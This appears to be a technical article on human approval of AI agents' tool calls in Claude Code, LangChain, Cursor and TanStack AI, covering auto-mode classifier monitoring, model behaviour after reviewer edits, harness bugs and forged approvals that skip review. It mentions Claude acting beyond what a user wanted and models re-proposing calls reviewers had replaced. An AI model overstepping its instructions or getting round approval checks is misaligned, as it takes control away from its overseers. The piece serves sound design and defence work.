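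Users scrutinize plans more than individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of the requests. Some of the rejected plans are probably requests for revision, since the option to refuse a plan is called "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change. Plans also come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, so users seem more likely to edit a plan carefully than one of many shell commands.

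### Auto mode and what remains to edit

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283, new terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use its configuration for US health privacy law. Claude Code now asks before each action only in Manual mode.

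In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then approves most reading and most file edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not their results, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. It can allow or block an action, but can't rewrite it. If it blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

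In auto mode, therefore, a model approves or rejects tool calls and gives feedback. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. By subtraction, both allowed 110. The classifier did less well on real incidents. In an earlier test described by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic made all these measurements of its own product, and 52 actions is a small sample.

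If a hook changes a call's input after a classifier has reviewed it, the classifier has approved a different call from the one that would run. Anthropic explains that in some cases Claude Code then denies the call with the message "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it". Claude can write the changed version as a new call, which goes through review. If the hook changes the input again, Claude Code ignores the change and runs the call the classifier reviewed.

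This procedure turns an edit into a new proposal. Like rejecting with feedback, it adds a step but provides binding and an accurate transcript. Anthropic exempts some hooks, including many that change shell commands and file edits, so the protection is partial.

Auto mode removes most chances for people to edit. The file comparison in VS Code normally appears only in Manual mode, because auto mode approves most file changes without showing them first. Users can still edit plans. They can also write ask rules to force a prompt for particular commands, such as `git push`, but that prompt doesn't let them edit the command.

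Applications built with the SDK are now the main place where a person can edit Claude's tool calls. From version 2.1.302, these applications start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. The developer decides what the reviewer can change and has to add the steps the callback leaves out, such as telling Claude about the edit and checking the edited arguments.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

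## What the model does after an edit in LangChain

Even if the harness runs a reviewer's edited tool call exactly as written, the agent may still go wrong at its next step. In November 2025, LangChain users reported that the model sometimes responded to an edit by proposing its original call again. LangChain now notifies the model of edits, but its manual still warns that a large edit may lead the model to run a tool more than once.

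### An email proposed twice

The most detailed report is *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, in which the GitHub user lesong36 posted a short test program and its full log. The program gave gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, one tool for reading emails and another for sending them. Only the sending tool required approval. Both tools were dummies that returned text, so no real email went out.

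The log runs as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to read the email labeled `email_001`.
2. The user also asks it to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello".
3. The model calls the reading tool.
4. The tool returns an email about a meeting the next day.
5. The model calls the reading tool again and calls the sending tool in the same turn. The harness pauses the second call, and the reviewer replaces the recipient, changes the subject to "this is a test" and changes the body to "don't reply".
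6. The reading tool returns the same email as before.
7. The sending tool reports success, with the subject "this is a test".
8. The model calls the sending tool again, with the original recipient, the subject "Test" and the body "Hello".

The harness would pause this last call too, so the reviewer would have to reject an email they had already replaced. If the reviewer approved it without looking, the original recipient would get the email the reviewer had meant to stop.

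According to lesong36, the model repeats the call because the user's request still looks unfulfilled. The user asked for an email with the subject "Test", and the tool reported sending one with a different subject. The log supports this. In the finished log, the model's first email call contains the reviewer's words instead of its own. If the model read that version, the "Test" and "Hello" in its repeated call could only have come from the user's request. If it had been copying its last call, it would have proposed "this is a test" again.

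However, gpt-5-nano also read the same email twice, and nobody had edited that call. The model may have been prone to repeating tool calls, and a single log isn't enough to tell how much the edit contributed.

The reviewer's decision included a message asking the model to drop the original call, but that message does not appear in the log. LangChain's newer approval mode lets reviewers attach a message to a rejection, but its edit format still has no field for one, so they can't tell the model why they changed a call.

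Another GitHub user, hopegood, reported the same problem in a separate issue (33784), with an agent that answered questions about the weather and simple arithmetic. After hopegood edited a tool's argument, the model called the tool again with the original argument. Repeating a weather search does little harm, but the same behavior could be expensive with a tool that makes payments.

### Rewriting the transcript

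One remedy is to rewrite the transcript so that the model appears to have proposed the edited call. LangChain was apparently doing this already, since lesong36's log shows the edited arguments in the model's message. Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop_middleware_single_tool_edit()* reproduces one of LangChain's automated tests from early 2026, which checks that the model's message contains the edited arguments under the original call ID.

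A student on DeepLearning.AI's forum suggested the same remedy in *Update Current State Issue*. In a course exercise, the student had changed a weather search from LA to Louisiana, but the model's question in the transcript was still about LA. Because the results were for Louisiana, the model searched for LA again. The student asked whether the exercise should have updated the model's output as well as the search. In the tutorial, the model had accepted the Louisiana results, perhaps because LA is also the postal abbreviation for Louisiana.

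Rewriting the model's call would make it match the search results, but the user's question would still be about LA. In lesong36's test, a mismatch with the user's request was apparently enough to make the model issue another call.

Rewriting the transcript can even give the model a better reason to propose its original email again. In lesong36's rewritten transcript, the user asked for "Test" and the model appears to have sent "this is a test" by mistake. Proposing the correct email would be a sensible response to such a mistake.

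The method works better when the reviewer is correcting the model's mistake. If the salesperson fixes the address on the misaddressed quote, the rewritten transcript contains a request for an email to Maria Lopes and a call that sends her one, so the model has nothing left to correct. In lesong36's test, by contrast, the edit made the call match the request less closely.

The drawback is that a rewritten transcript falsely credits the model with words that a person wrote. If a company used its transcripts to count how often the agent chose the wrong recipient, it would miss every mistake that a reviewer had corrected. If the reviewer introduced a mistake, the company would blame the model for it. And if the user later asked the agent why it wrote "don't reply", the model would have to explain a choice that the reviewer made.

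### A proposed fix in five parts

On November 3, 2025, zhangzhefang-github (2025) proposed a change to LangChain's code, pull request 33789, to fix both bug reports. It grew over the next few days as each attempt exposed another problem:

1. The first version replaced the model's message with a new one that contained the edited call. zhangzhefang-github thought that LangChain's existing edits were not surviving when it saved the run, although lesong36's log suggests that they were.
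2. The second version added a note before the tool ran, telling the model that the user had edited the call.
3. That note turned out to be too far from the model's next reply, so the third version added a reminder after the tool's result.
4. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to repeat the call. zhangzhefang-github rewrote the reminder partly in capitals, with phrases such as "DO NOT execute this tool again" and "The task is COMPLETE".
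5. OpenAI's service then rejected the transcript. It requires a tool's result to come directly after the call, and the first note stood between them. zhangzhefang-github moved the note into the model's own message.

The automated tests had missed the ordering problem because they used a fake model that accepted messages in any order. lesong36 found it by trying the fix with OpenAI's service.

After the note was moved, the model might treat it as its own text. A later revision surrounded the note with rows of equals signs and labeled it "NOT AI RESPONSE". The reminder after the result was formatted as a user message. In the transcript, the edited call and the note would therefore have appeared to come from the model, and the reminder from the user, though neither had written them.

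The reminder also stated that the task was complete, which the harness had no way to determine. If a user asks an agent to email three customers and the reviewer edits the first email, two emails still have to be sent, and the reminder might cause the model to stop before sending them.

With the stronger wording, zhangzhefang-github saw no repeated calls from Llama 3.3 70B, but didn't report how many times they tried it. They still advised developers to add a standing instruction that a tool's result means the tool has already run.

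A LangChain maintainer, sydney-runkle, called this "a super tricky problem to solve" and did not want to "over-engineer" the prompts that LangChain adds in the background. LangChain doesn't appear to have merged the fix. The pull request showed no merge in mid-November 2025, and the functions it would have added are missing from Supermodel Tools' *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware Class*, which reproduces the code from early 2026. As of November 2026, they are also missing from LangChain's technical reference for the approval feature, *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*.

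### The edit notice

LangChain now has a simpler remedy, which leaves the model's call in the transcript and puts an edit notice in front of the tool's result. The default notice gives the model five pieces of information:

- A human reviewer replaced the call before it ran.
- The call in the model's message is the one the model wrote, not the one that ran.
- The change was intentional and authorized.
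- The model should not issue its original call again.
- The harness ran this tool with these arguments instead.

The tool's ordinary result follows the notice. In lesong36's test, the model would have learned that a person deliberately changed the subject to "this is a test". The email still wouldn't match the user's request, but the model would have an explanation other than its own mistake. Because the notice is part of the tool's result, it avoids the ordering error that OpenAI's service raised.

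The four approaches leave different records:

| What the harness does | Call shown as the model's | What someone can learn from the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites the call | The edited call | What ran, but not that anyone changed it |
| Rewrites the call and adds notes, as in pull request 33789 | The edited call | What ran and that someone changed it, but not what the model wrote |
| Leaves the call and adds nothing, as in Claude Code's silent edits | The original call | What the model wrote, but not what ran unless the tool's result includes it |
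| Leaves the call and adds an edit notice | The original call | What the model wrote, what ran, and that a reviewer made the change |

The edit notice produces the most accurate transcript of the four. However, its default text doesn't identify the reviewer or give their reason, so a company that needs those details has to record them elsewhere.

Some applications don't get the notice. In the JavaScript version, LangChain documents it only for the newer approval mode, which developers have to turn on. LangChain attaches a hidden label to the messages it writes when a reviewer rejects a call, so that an application can distinguish them from real tool results, but it doesn't label the results of edited calls. To display "edited by a reviewer" next to an email, an application has to keep track of the edits itself.

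The instruction not to repeat the original call will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agent proposes sending a newsletter to 500 customers, and the reviewer changes the recipient to their own address to preview it. The reviewer may well want the original call next, but the model has been told not to make it. A developer whose reviewers work this way should reword the notice. Developers who use Claude may also want to test a version without the instruction, because Anthropic advises wording such notes as statements of fact.

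LangChain gives no figures for how often models repeat a call with or without the notice. The models named in the 2025 reports are small or older, so the reports are weak evidence about how often current models make this mistake.

### How much to change

LangChain advises reviewers to make edits "conservatively". It warns that significant changes may cause the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

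The number of words changed is a poor guide to this risk. lesong36's reviewer replaced only an address and two very short phrases. If a user asked for a quote for 40 units, deleting the zero would contradict the request. But if the user asked only for "a quote", the reviewer could probably rewrite most of the email's wording safely, because the result would still be a quote.

Reviewers would do better to check whether the edited call still does what the user asked. If it doesn't, rejecting the call with feedback may be better than editing it, because feedback gives the model a new instruction. The user could also change the request in an ordinary message.

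This matters more when the reviewer is an independent approver. A salesperson who corrects an address is usually making the call match their own request more closely. A manager who cuts a discount from 20% to 10% is overruling the salesperson, whose request for 20% remains in the transcript. Without a clear notice of the change, the model may treat the lower discount as an error and propose 20% again.

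### Which tools a reviewer may edit

Developers set which decisions reviewers can make for each tool. LangChain's sample policy lets reviewers edit file writes but not SQL database commands, and LangChain doesn't explain why.

A plausible reason is the damage that a slip can do. One of LangChain's sample commands deletes old orders:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'
```

If a reviewer accidentally removed everything after `orders`, the command would delete every order in the table. Schema validation wouldn't catch this, because the argument would still be text. A bad file edit can also do damage, but it usually affects only one file, and a programmer can often restore the earlier version.

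LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a reference for the JavaScript version from June 2026, gives other examples with different rules. A database administrator may edit the SQL under review, but a manager may only approve or reject a call to a tool that deletes records. These examples suggest matching the allowed decisions to the reviewer's job, because an administrator can repair a query, while a manager may know whether records should be deleted without knowing how to write the query.

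In one of the same reference's examples, the reviewer may only approve or reject emails, although the manual's standard example of an edit is changing an email's recipient. Developers therefore can't treat the examples as firm advice about particular tools.

In another example, reviewers can approve or edit a file but not reject it. A reviewer who doesn't want the file would have to change the call to something harmless or leave it waiting. The Model Context Protocol recommends that people always be able to deny a call, and a developer who allows editing has little reason to leave out rejection.

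Developers can also write a function that determines whether a particular call needs review. A sample function from LangChain pauses SQL commands unless they begin with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading data. LangChain runs the function again after the reviewer answers. If the function no longer requires a review, the harness runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

A company might pause only emails written outside working hours. If an agent proposes one at 9 p.m. and a manager rejects it at 9 a.m., the function that decides whether to pause runs again during working hours and lets the email go out. The harness would ignore an edit too. The function should therefore depend only on things that can't change while the call is waiting, such as the call's arguments.

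### Changing the tool as well as the arguments

In LangChain's default approval mode, called batched mode, the harness pauses once for all the calls that need review in a model's turn. The application returns a list of decisions in the same order as the calls. An edit in this mode includes a tool name, so a reviewer could turn a call to `send_email` into a call to `save_draft`.

This freedom can let a reviewer get around the list of allowed decisions. The sample policy doesn't let reviewers edit SQL calls, but it does let them edit a call that writes a file, and in batched mode that edit could name the SQL tool and supply any command. LangChain doesn't describe a check that applies the SQL tool's own rule to the new call. A developer who relies on the per-tool list should have the application refuse edits that change the tool's name.

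The order of the decisions also matters. Suppose the model proposes the misaddressed quote and a payment, and the reviewer corrects the email's recipient and approves the payment. If the application returns the two decisions in the wrong order, the approval sends the original email to Maria Lopez. The edit replaces the payment with the corrected email to Maria Lopes, so both women receive the quote and the payment isn't made.

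Per-call mode avoids both problems. The JavaScript version gained it on October 15, 2026, according to LangChain's *Changelog*. The harness pauses separately for each call and uses the pause's ID to match the decision to it. The harness also indicates to the application which decisions it will accept. An edit has to keep the tool's name, and its arguments generally have to fit the tool's schema. LangChain plans to make per-call mode the default in its next major release.

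A reviewer who wants a different tool now has to reject the call and ask for that tool. This takes another round, but the new call is subject to the rules for the tool it uses.

The validation has gaps. In the Python version, the harness ignores any argument that the tool doesn't declare. If a reviewer adds a `cc` field to an email tool that has none, the email goes out without copying anyone. LangChain explains that custom checks on a tool's arguments run only when the tool does. If such a check caps refunds at $500, a reviewer can still submit an edit for $600, and the call will fail only after the approval.

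In Python, the harness doesn't check edits to a tool call if the developer described the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a common format for specifying data, instead of with the Pydantic library. The JavaScript version has a similar limit.

### When a tool runs twice

LangChain warns that in per-call mode a tool can also run twice without any mistake by the model. If an application submits several decisions together and one is invalid, the harness may run the tools for the valid ones but still list those calls as pending. If the reviewer answers them again, the tools run a second time.

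For example, suppose a reviewer corrects an email and approves a $300 refund, but the editing form drops the email's body. The application submits both decisions together and gets an error. The refund may already have gone through, but the reviewer's screen still shows it as waiting for approval. If it did go through and the reviewer approves it again, the customer receives $600. LangChain tells developers to validate the decisions before submitting them together, or to submit them one at a time.

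A developer could also make the refund tool refuse to run twice for the same call ID. That would prevent the second refund, but it wouldn't stop the repeated email in lesong36's test, because the model's second call had a new ID. In that case, the reviewer would have to recognize the email they had already replaced.

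## Edited commands that ran unedited in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can run shell commands. In the winter of 2025–26, its approval prompt let users edit a proposed command, but when they pressed Run, Cursor ran the original. This left the reviewer with the wrong idea of what had run, unlike in LangChain, where the harness ran the edits correctly but the model's later output was confused.

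### Why users wanted to edit commands

Most of the requests were for small fixes. A post on Cursor's forum, *Make AI-Generated Terminal Commands Editable*, gave this example:

```bash
mv file.txt /path/to/destination && echo "moved" && ls -la
```

The command moves a file, prints "moved" and lists the contents of a folder. A user who wants only to move the file could delete the rest in a second. Asking the agent for a new command takes longer and, according to the post, also wastes Cursor's "fast requests" to the model.

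In another thread, *Manual Terminal execution*, a user's agent often chose the wrong version of Python. Canceling the command stopped the agent halfway through its work and used up a request. The user had considered specifying the right version in the agent's standing rules but thought this wouldn't fully solve the problem. They were advised to "edit the command and then click run command", which worked once they updated Cursor.

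Users of Windsurf, a rival code editor, had similar complaints. Eskandari, in *Terminal feature suggestion*, asked for an "edit command" option beside accept and reject. Eskandari also wanted to be able to explain a rejection, or to run the correct command personally and give the agent the result.

Posts like these show why people want to edit commands, but not how many do. The most popular complaint, *Agents terminals are read only*, is about a September 2025 update that stopped users from typing in the agent's terminals. Its first post received 26 likes, but most of the replies came from people who wanted to enter a password, stop a stuck program or work in the same terminal as the agent. Only a few mentioned changing the agent's commands.

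### How editing broke

In an early report from June 2025, *Terminal commands not changing when i clearly edit the terminal command*, a user described replacing `mvn compile`, which builds a Java program, with `docker ps`, which lists running containers. Cursor still ran `mvn compile`. The user estimated that this happened 70–80% of the time, and thought edits worked only when the agent was waiting to read the command's output. This may have been a different bug from the later one. An intermittent fault is especially likely to mislead reviewers, because a few successful edits give them a reason to trust the next one.

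The December report, *Editing agent terminal commands still runs the original command*, concerned version 2.1.50. Its steps were simple:

1. Set Cursor to "Ask Every Time", so that it pauses before each command.
2. Ask the agent to run a command.
3. Change the command in the approval prompt.
4. Press Run.
5. Cursor runs the command the agent originally wrote.

The user said that earlier versions had run the edited command and called the new behavior "misleading UX". Cursor's staff replied that an update seemed to have broken the feature, and asked for a video.

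A January 2026 report on version 2.3.41, *Shell tool command edits are not respected*, described the same fault. By then the staff called it a known issue. They told users to approve the original command, or cancel it and ask the agent for the one they wanted. The second option is rejecting with feedback, which adds the extra round that editing was supposed to save. After another user wrote, "Please fix or disable editing in the meantime," the staff repeated the advice to reject the command.

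The prompt still accepted edits in version 2.4.22, built on January 26. In *Agent Mode Ignores User-Modified Commands in Terminal*, a user changed `python3` to `python3.11`. The screen showed the edited command in red, but Cursor ran the original. A careful user could discover the problem only afterward, when a "Ran command" label showed the original command.

Cursor's staff eventually said in their main thread about the bug that a recent update had addressed it. A user thanked them and said commands were now "uneditable". If that user's experience was typical, Cursor fixed the bug by removing the ability to edit commands, much as the user in January had suggested. The staff's message has no clear date, but the fix must have come after the January 26 build, so the bug lasted at least seven weeks, counting from the December 6 build in the first of these winter reports.

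The evidence that the bug existed is good. People reported it on macOS, Windows and Linux, and Cursor's staff acknowledged it. One user said it happened with any AI model, which fits a fault in the harness. The forum posts don't show how many people it affected, because users who never noticed that the original command had run wouldn't have reported it. The users in these threads were mostly changing test commands or Python versions, and none of them described losing data.

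### Why an ignored edit is worse than no edit option

The consequences could have been much worse with a command that deletes files. Suppose a project has a folder named `reports`, which contains one folder of drafts and another of signed reports. The agent is clearing out old drafts and proposes this command, which deletes the whole `reports` folder without asking for confirmation:

```bash
rm -rf reports
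```

The reviewer spots the mistake and narrows the command:

```bash
rm -rf reports/drafts
```

They press Run, and Cursor runs the first command. The signed reports are gone.

| What the prompt allows | What a careful reviewer does | What the harness deletes | What the reviewer believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing that works | Narrows the command and runs it | The drafts | The drafts are gone |
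| No editing | Rejects the command and asks for a narrower one | Nothing yet | Nothing is gone |
| Editing that the harness ignores | Narrows the command and runs it | The drafts and the signed reports | Only the drafts are gone |

If the prompt had been read-only, this reviewer would have refused the command. They pressed Run only because the broken edit box led them to think they had made it safe. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most people approved a dangerous command, apparently because they missed or underestimated the danger, whereas this reviewer recognized the danger and the command still ran.

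The fault also affects only commands that someone has decided to change. People edit commands because they have found something wrong with them, and some of those commands are dangerous. A harness that ran the wrong command at random would usually do little damage, because most commands are safe.

The reviewer may also be slow to discover the loss, because they have no reason to check on the signed reports. A backup that still contains them might expire before anyone looks. If the agent reports that it deleted the `reports` folder, as its unedited command did, a reviewer who remembers narrowing the command might notice the difference, or might take the agent's wording as careless.

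A product can allow editing without this bug, but an edit box creates a second version of the command, and the harness has to run the right one. A read-only prompt avoids this risk because there is only one version. Developers who offer editing should have an automatic test that changes a command in the real prompt and checks what runs. Users can run the same test with a harmless command, by changing `echo one` to `echo two` and looking at the output. They should repeat it after updates, since editing in Cursor had worked before it broke.

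In *No longer can edit the agent terminal commands*, a Cursor 2.0 user clicked on a command that had already run. A text cursor appeared, but typing did nothing. This was confusing and annoying, but the user could see that the text hadn't changed. The later bug was more dangerous because the screen showed the edit as if it had worked.

### Approving arguments nobody could see

In the summer of 2026, Cursor users reported a more basic problem. The approval prompt no longer showed the arguments of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as tools that query databases or move files, even though the protocol recommends showing arguments.

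In the main thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, one user wrote that people could now either deny the call and demand an explanation from the agent, or "approve and pray". Another pointed out that Cursor's documentation still told users to click an arrow to see the arguments, though the arrow was missing.

In *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, a user could read a database command only after it had run. Cursor's staff called this a known regression. In *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, a user had given the agent read-only access to the database and didn't want to allow writes until they could review its commands. They had also tried the "Detailed" setting for tool calls, but staff explained that it affects only how Cursor groups completed calls, not the approval prompt.

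Cursor also has an automatic reviewer, which can block a call and pass it to the user. One person wanted to check the text of a document before the agent created it, but the prompt showed only a summary of the action.

The staff advised users to make sure that risky tools always stopped for approval, and to ask the agent to write out the exact arguments in the chat before each call. The second measure is weak. The text in the chat and the tool call are separate pieces of output, and nothing guarantees that they match. For example, the agent could write this in the chat:

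```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 20 WHERE id = 7
```

If the agent then leaves `WHERE id = 7` out of the actual call, every product will cost $20. The reviewer would see only the tool's name, `execute_sql`, and would probably approve. The staff's other suggestion, to give the agent read-only access where possible, is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent describing its call correctly.

The complaints cover several versions, including builds dated from July 12 to August 6, 2026. A user then reported that version 3.15.12, a nightly build (an early release for testing) dated August 7, had fixed the problem. As with the editing bug, staff confirmed the fault, but the threads don't show how many people approved calls they couldn't read or whether any of those calls did damage.

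Hidden arguments are a problem for both kinds of approval gate, because a reviewer who can't see the recipient can't correct it or responsibly approve it. Removing the edit option therefore wouldn't have helped. According to *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*, the prompt in an earlier version of Cursor, 2.0.18, could even show a generic placeholder until the tool's real name loaded. The staff advised users to wait a moment before approving.

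### What VS Code and Gemini CLI allow

Cursor is based on Microsoft's VS Code, which has its own AI agents and has also moved away from letting users edit tool calls. In December 2025, VS Code's *Use tools in chat* still explained how to open a tool's details, edit any of its input parameters and select Allow to run the modified version.

Users of VS Code's Copilot agent can no longer edit a tool call in the general approval prompt or the one for terminal commands. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* tells them to skip a wrong call and explain to the agent what to change. They can still edit calls in some prompts for tools from extensions, and in some prompts in an older harness that Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. The guide doesn't give a reason for the change, so the change isn't evidence that editing had caused problems in VS Code.

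Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, treats files and commands differently. Its *IDE Integration* page says users can modify a proposed file change in their code editor before accepting it, but its *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* page describes no way to edit a command before it runs. Claude Code makes the same distinction between files in VS Code and commands at the terminal.

When a reviewer edits a file change in Gemini CLI, saving the file counts as accepting the change. Many programmers save every few seconds out of habit, so someone with two corrections to make could save after the first and approve a version that still contains the second mistake. A separate Accept button would avoid this if saving only kept the draft.

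Fewer people now use Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, it stopped serving individual accounts on June 18, 2026, though companies with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions kept their access. Google directed individual users to its Antigravity products, and said in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that the replacement would lack some features at first.

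## Edited arguments as an attack surface in TanStack AI

Coding tools such as Cursor often show the approval prompt on the same computer that runs the command. In a web application, the reviewer decides in a browser, but the tool runs on a company's server. The browser sends the decision to the server in a message over the internet, and an attacker may be able to forge or alter that message. If reviewers can edit tool calls, the message may also contain new arguments, such as a different recipient for a payment.

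TanStack AI is a toolkit for building AI chat into web applications. In its 0.x versions, reviewers could only approve or reject a tool call, according to TanStack's *Migration*. Version 1.0 also lets them replace the arguments.

### From the browser to the server

TanStack's usual example is a tool called `transfer`, which takes an amount and a recipient. TanStack's *Overview* describes how one approval becomes two runs of the agent:

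1. The user asks the agent to send 20 to Ada, and the model calls `transfer`.
2. The developer has marked the tool as needing approval, so the server ends the run without making the transfer.
3. The browser shows the pending transfer with buttons to approve or reject it.
4. The browser starts a second run by sending the server the decision and the full message history.
5. The server rebuilds the paused call from that history and continues.

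The browser keeps the history and sends it back to the server, so the server needs no database. But the server must then rely on the browser's copy for what the model proposed.

To change the amount to 12, the application would send a decision like this:

```typescript
interrupt.resolveInterrupt(true, {
  editedArgs: { recipient: "Ada", amount: 12 },
  payload: { note: "Ada's invoice was for $12" }
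});
```

The `true` approves the call and `editedArgs` replaces all of its arguments. The note is for the company's records, and the tool never receives it. TanStack's *Tool Approval* doesn't allow edits on a rejection, though a rejection can include a reason for the model to read.

The tool's schema requires a positive number for the amount and some text for the recipient. The server checks edited arguments against the schema just before the tool runs, as it does for arguments the model wrote. If the browser has the schema, it also checks the edits and doesn't send any that don't fit. The browser check helps honest reviewers avoid mistakes but doesn't stop an attacker, who can send the server a message without using the page.

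If an invalid edit does reach the server, the tool doesn't run and the model gets the error. Unlike in LangChain's per-call mode, the reviewer can't correct the edit, because the server has already used up the approval.

### Replacing arguments or merging them

Some systems merge the reviewer's changes into the original call instead of replacing all its arguments. For example, in the *Approval Workflows* of ai-tool-guard, an add-on for the AI SDK, the application returns only the changed arguments, and the harness overwrites the matching originals.

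The two methods can produce different transfers from the same correction. Suppose the transfer tool also has an optional `repeat` argument, and the model proposes this:

```json
{ "recipient": "Ada", "amount": 120, "repeat": "monthly" }
```

The reviewer wants to pay Ada $12 once. They fill in a form that shows only the recipient and the amount.

| | Full replacement | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
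| What the application sends | `recipient: "Ada"`, `amount: 12` | `amount: 12` |
| What the harness runs | $12 to Ada, once | $12 to Ada every month |
| Cost after a year | $12 | $144 |

With merging, an argument that is left out keeps its old value. To cancel the monthly payments, the application would have to send a new value for `repeat`.

Full replacement can cause the opposite mistake. If the model had included an invoice number, the same form would drop it, and Ada might not know what the payment was for. Schema validation would accept the call because the invoice number is optional.

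ai-tool-guard merges only the top level of the arguments. If the recipient were a group of fields containing a name and an account number, a reviewer who corrected only the name would replace the whole group and lose the account number. Depending on the tool, the call would either fail or run without it.

Both kinds of mistake happen because the reviewer sees only part of the call. The application should show every argument of the final call before the reviewer approves it. This is easier with full replacement, because the browser already has the complete edited call, while with merging the application has to combine the two versions first.

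Merging also complicates the record of what the reviewer approved. ai-tool-guard computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, from the tool's name and the original arguments. An auditor can use this hash to confirm what the model proposed, but not what ran after an edit. For that, the developer would need a second hash, computed from the merged call.

### What a forged reply can do

The security argument for approve-or-reject review is that a yes or no can only allow or block a call the server has already stored. If the server has stored a transfer of $20 to Ada, an attacker who forges a "yes" can make that transfer go through without the reviewer's consent, but can't change the recipient or the amount. If the server accepts edits, the attacker could try to send any amount to anyone.

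However, this argument assumes that the server has its own copy of the call or can verify the browser's copy. In TanStack's default setup, it can do neither. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* explains that the server validates the returned history, but the history "remains client-provided input". A forged history could therefore contain a call the model never made, along with an ordinary approval.

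| Where the server gets the pending call | What a forged yes could run | What a forged edit could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own storage, or a signed copy | The call the model proposed | Any call to that tool that passes the server's checks |
| Unsigned history from the browser | Any call that passes the server's checks | Any call that passes the server's checks |

Editing adds a lot to the attack surface in the first row and little in the second. Trusting unsigned history is a larger security problem than the edit form, and removing the form doesn't fix it.

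The AI SDK, which has no edit option, has the same weakness by default. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/provider-utils@5.0.0-canary.47*, from around June 2026, records a fix for a flaw that let clients forge approvals. The server now rechecks the arguments and the approval policy before running the tool. According to an AI SDK warning, a forged approval can still skip human review if the arguments are valid and the developer hasn't turned on signatures.

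Signatures conflict with editing because they bind an approval to the arguments the server signed. A reviewer's correction to those arguments would cause the same error as an attacker's change, according to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*.

A developer could have both by treating the edit as a new request. The reviewer changes the amount to $12, and the server checks the new transfer, signs it and sends it back for approval. This takes a second click but no extra model turn, and the reviewer approves exactly the transfer that will run.

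TanStack can also store pending calls on the server. An attacker would then need to forge an edit, not just an approval, to change the transfer. Storage also helps the server detect tampering, because the server can accept changes that arrive in `editedArgs` and refuse a reply if the rest of the history doesn't match its own copy.

### A transfer limit that an edit can bypass

Suppose a company lets its bookkeeper approve transfers of up to $1,000 and requires the finance manager to approve larger ones. The server applies this rule when the model proposes a transfer. The model proposes $800, and the bookkeeper tries to raise it to $900 but types $9,000.

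| Step | Rule checked only before the edit | Rule checked again after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes $800 | The bookkeeper may approve it | The bookkeeper may approve it |
| The bookkeeper enters $9,000 | The server doesn't apply the rule | The server sends the transfer to the finance manager |
| Result | $9,000 goes out, nine times the limit | Nothing goes out yet |

An attacker who forged the edit would get the same result. Schema validation wouldn't stop either of them, because 9,000 is a positive number. The developer could add a maximum of 1,000 to the schema, but that would also stop the finance manager from using the tool for larger transfers. The schema can't express the company's rule because it describes only the arguments, and the rule also depends on who is approving them.

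Limits on total spending have the same problem. If the company may send $5,000 a day and has already sent $4,500, a proposed transfer of $400 is within the limit. If a reviewer edits it to $900, the total would be $5,400. If the server adds the original $400 to its running total, it will record $4,900 and allow another $100. The server has to use the edited amount both when it checks the limit and when it updates the total.

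An approve-or-reject gate also needs a final check, because circumstances can change while a call is waiting. If two $400 transfers are pending on that same day, each is within the limit when the model proposes it, but if the reviewer approves both, the company will have sent $5,300. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, which the security nonprofit OWASP wrote for banks and developers, recommends a final check, just before a transaction runs, that the user properly authorized it.

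In TanStack AI, a developer can put such rules in middleware, code that runs between the model's call and the tool. Arcjet's *TanStack AI security guide* advises developers to keep these checks in place when a run resumes after approval, because a person may agree to a transfer that the policy doesn't allow them to make. Arcjet sells software for such checks, and its guide covers the 0.x versions, which didn't allow edits, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to edits.

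ai-tool-guard describes a policy check before the reviewer sees the call, but no second check after it merges the reviewer's changes. Claude Code's approval callback raises a similar concern, since it comes after the deny rules. By contrast, the AI SDK evaluates its policy again when the browser returns an approval, and a refusal by the server's policy blocks the call even if the approval has a valid signature.

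Developers can test for this gap by replacing the real transfer with a function that counts how often it runs, then proposing a transfer of $800, editing it to $9,000 and approving it as the bookkeeper. The count should stay at zero. Arcjet recommends a similar counter to confirm that blocked calls never reach the tool.

### Knowing who sent the edit

Policy checks are of limited use if the server misidentifies the approver. A forged edit for $900 would pass the bookkeeper's limit. The server therefore has to authenticate the sender using something an attacker can't simply type, such as a secure login.

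A name in an approval record may not come from a login. In ai-tool-guard's command-line example, the program asks for the approver's name and returns whatever they type. The Slack example takes the name from Slack's message about who pressed the button, which is better evidence of who approved the call, provided the server confirms that the message came from Slack.

In the Slack example, the buttons also send only a decision and the request's ID. The call stays in the server's memory, so the reply contains no arguments for an attacker to change. This design suits an approver who only needs to say yes or no from a phone.

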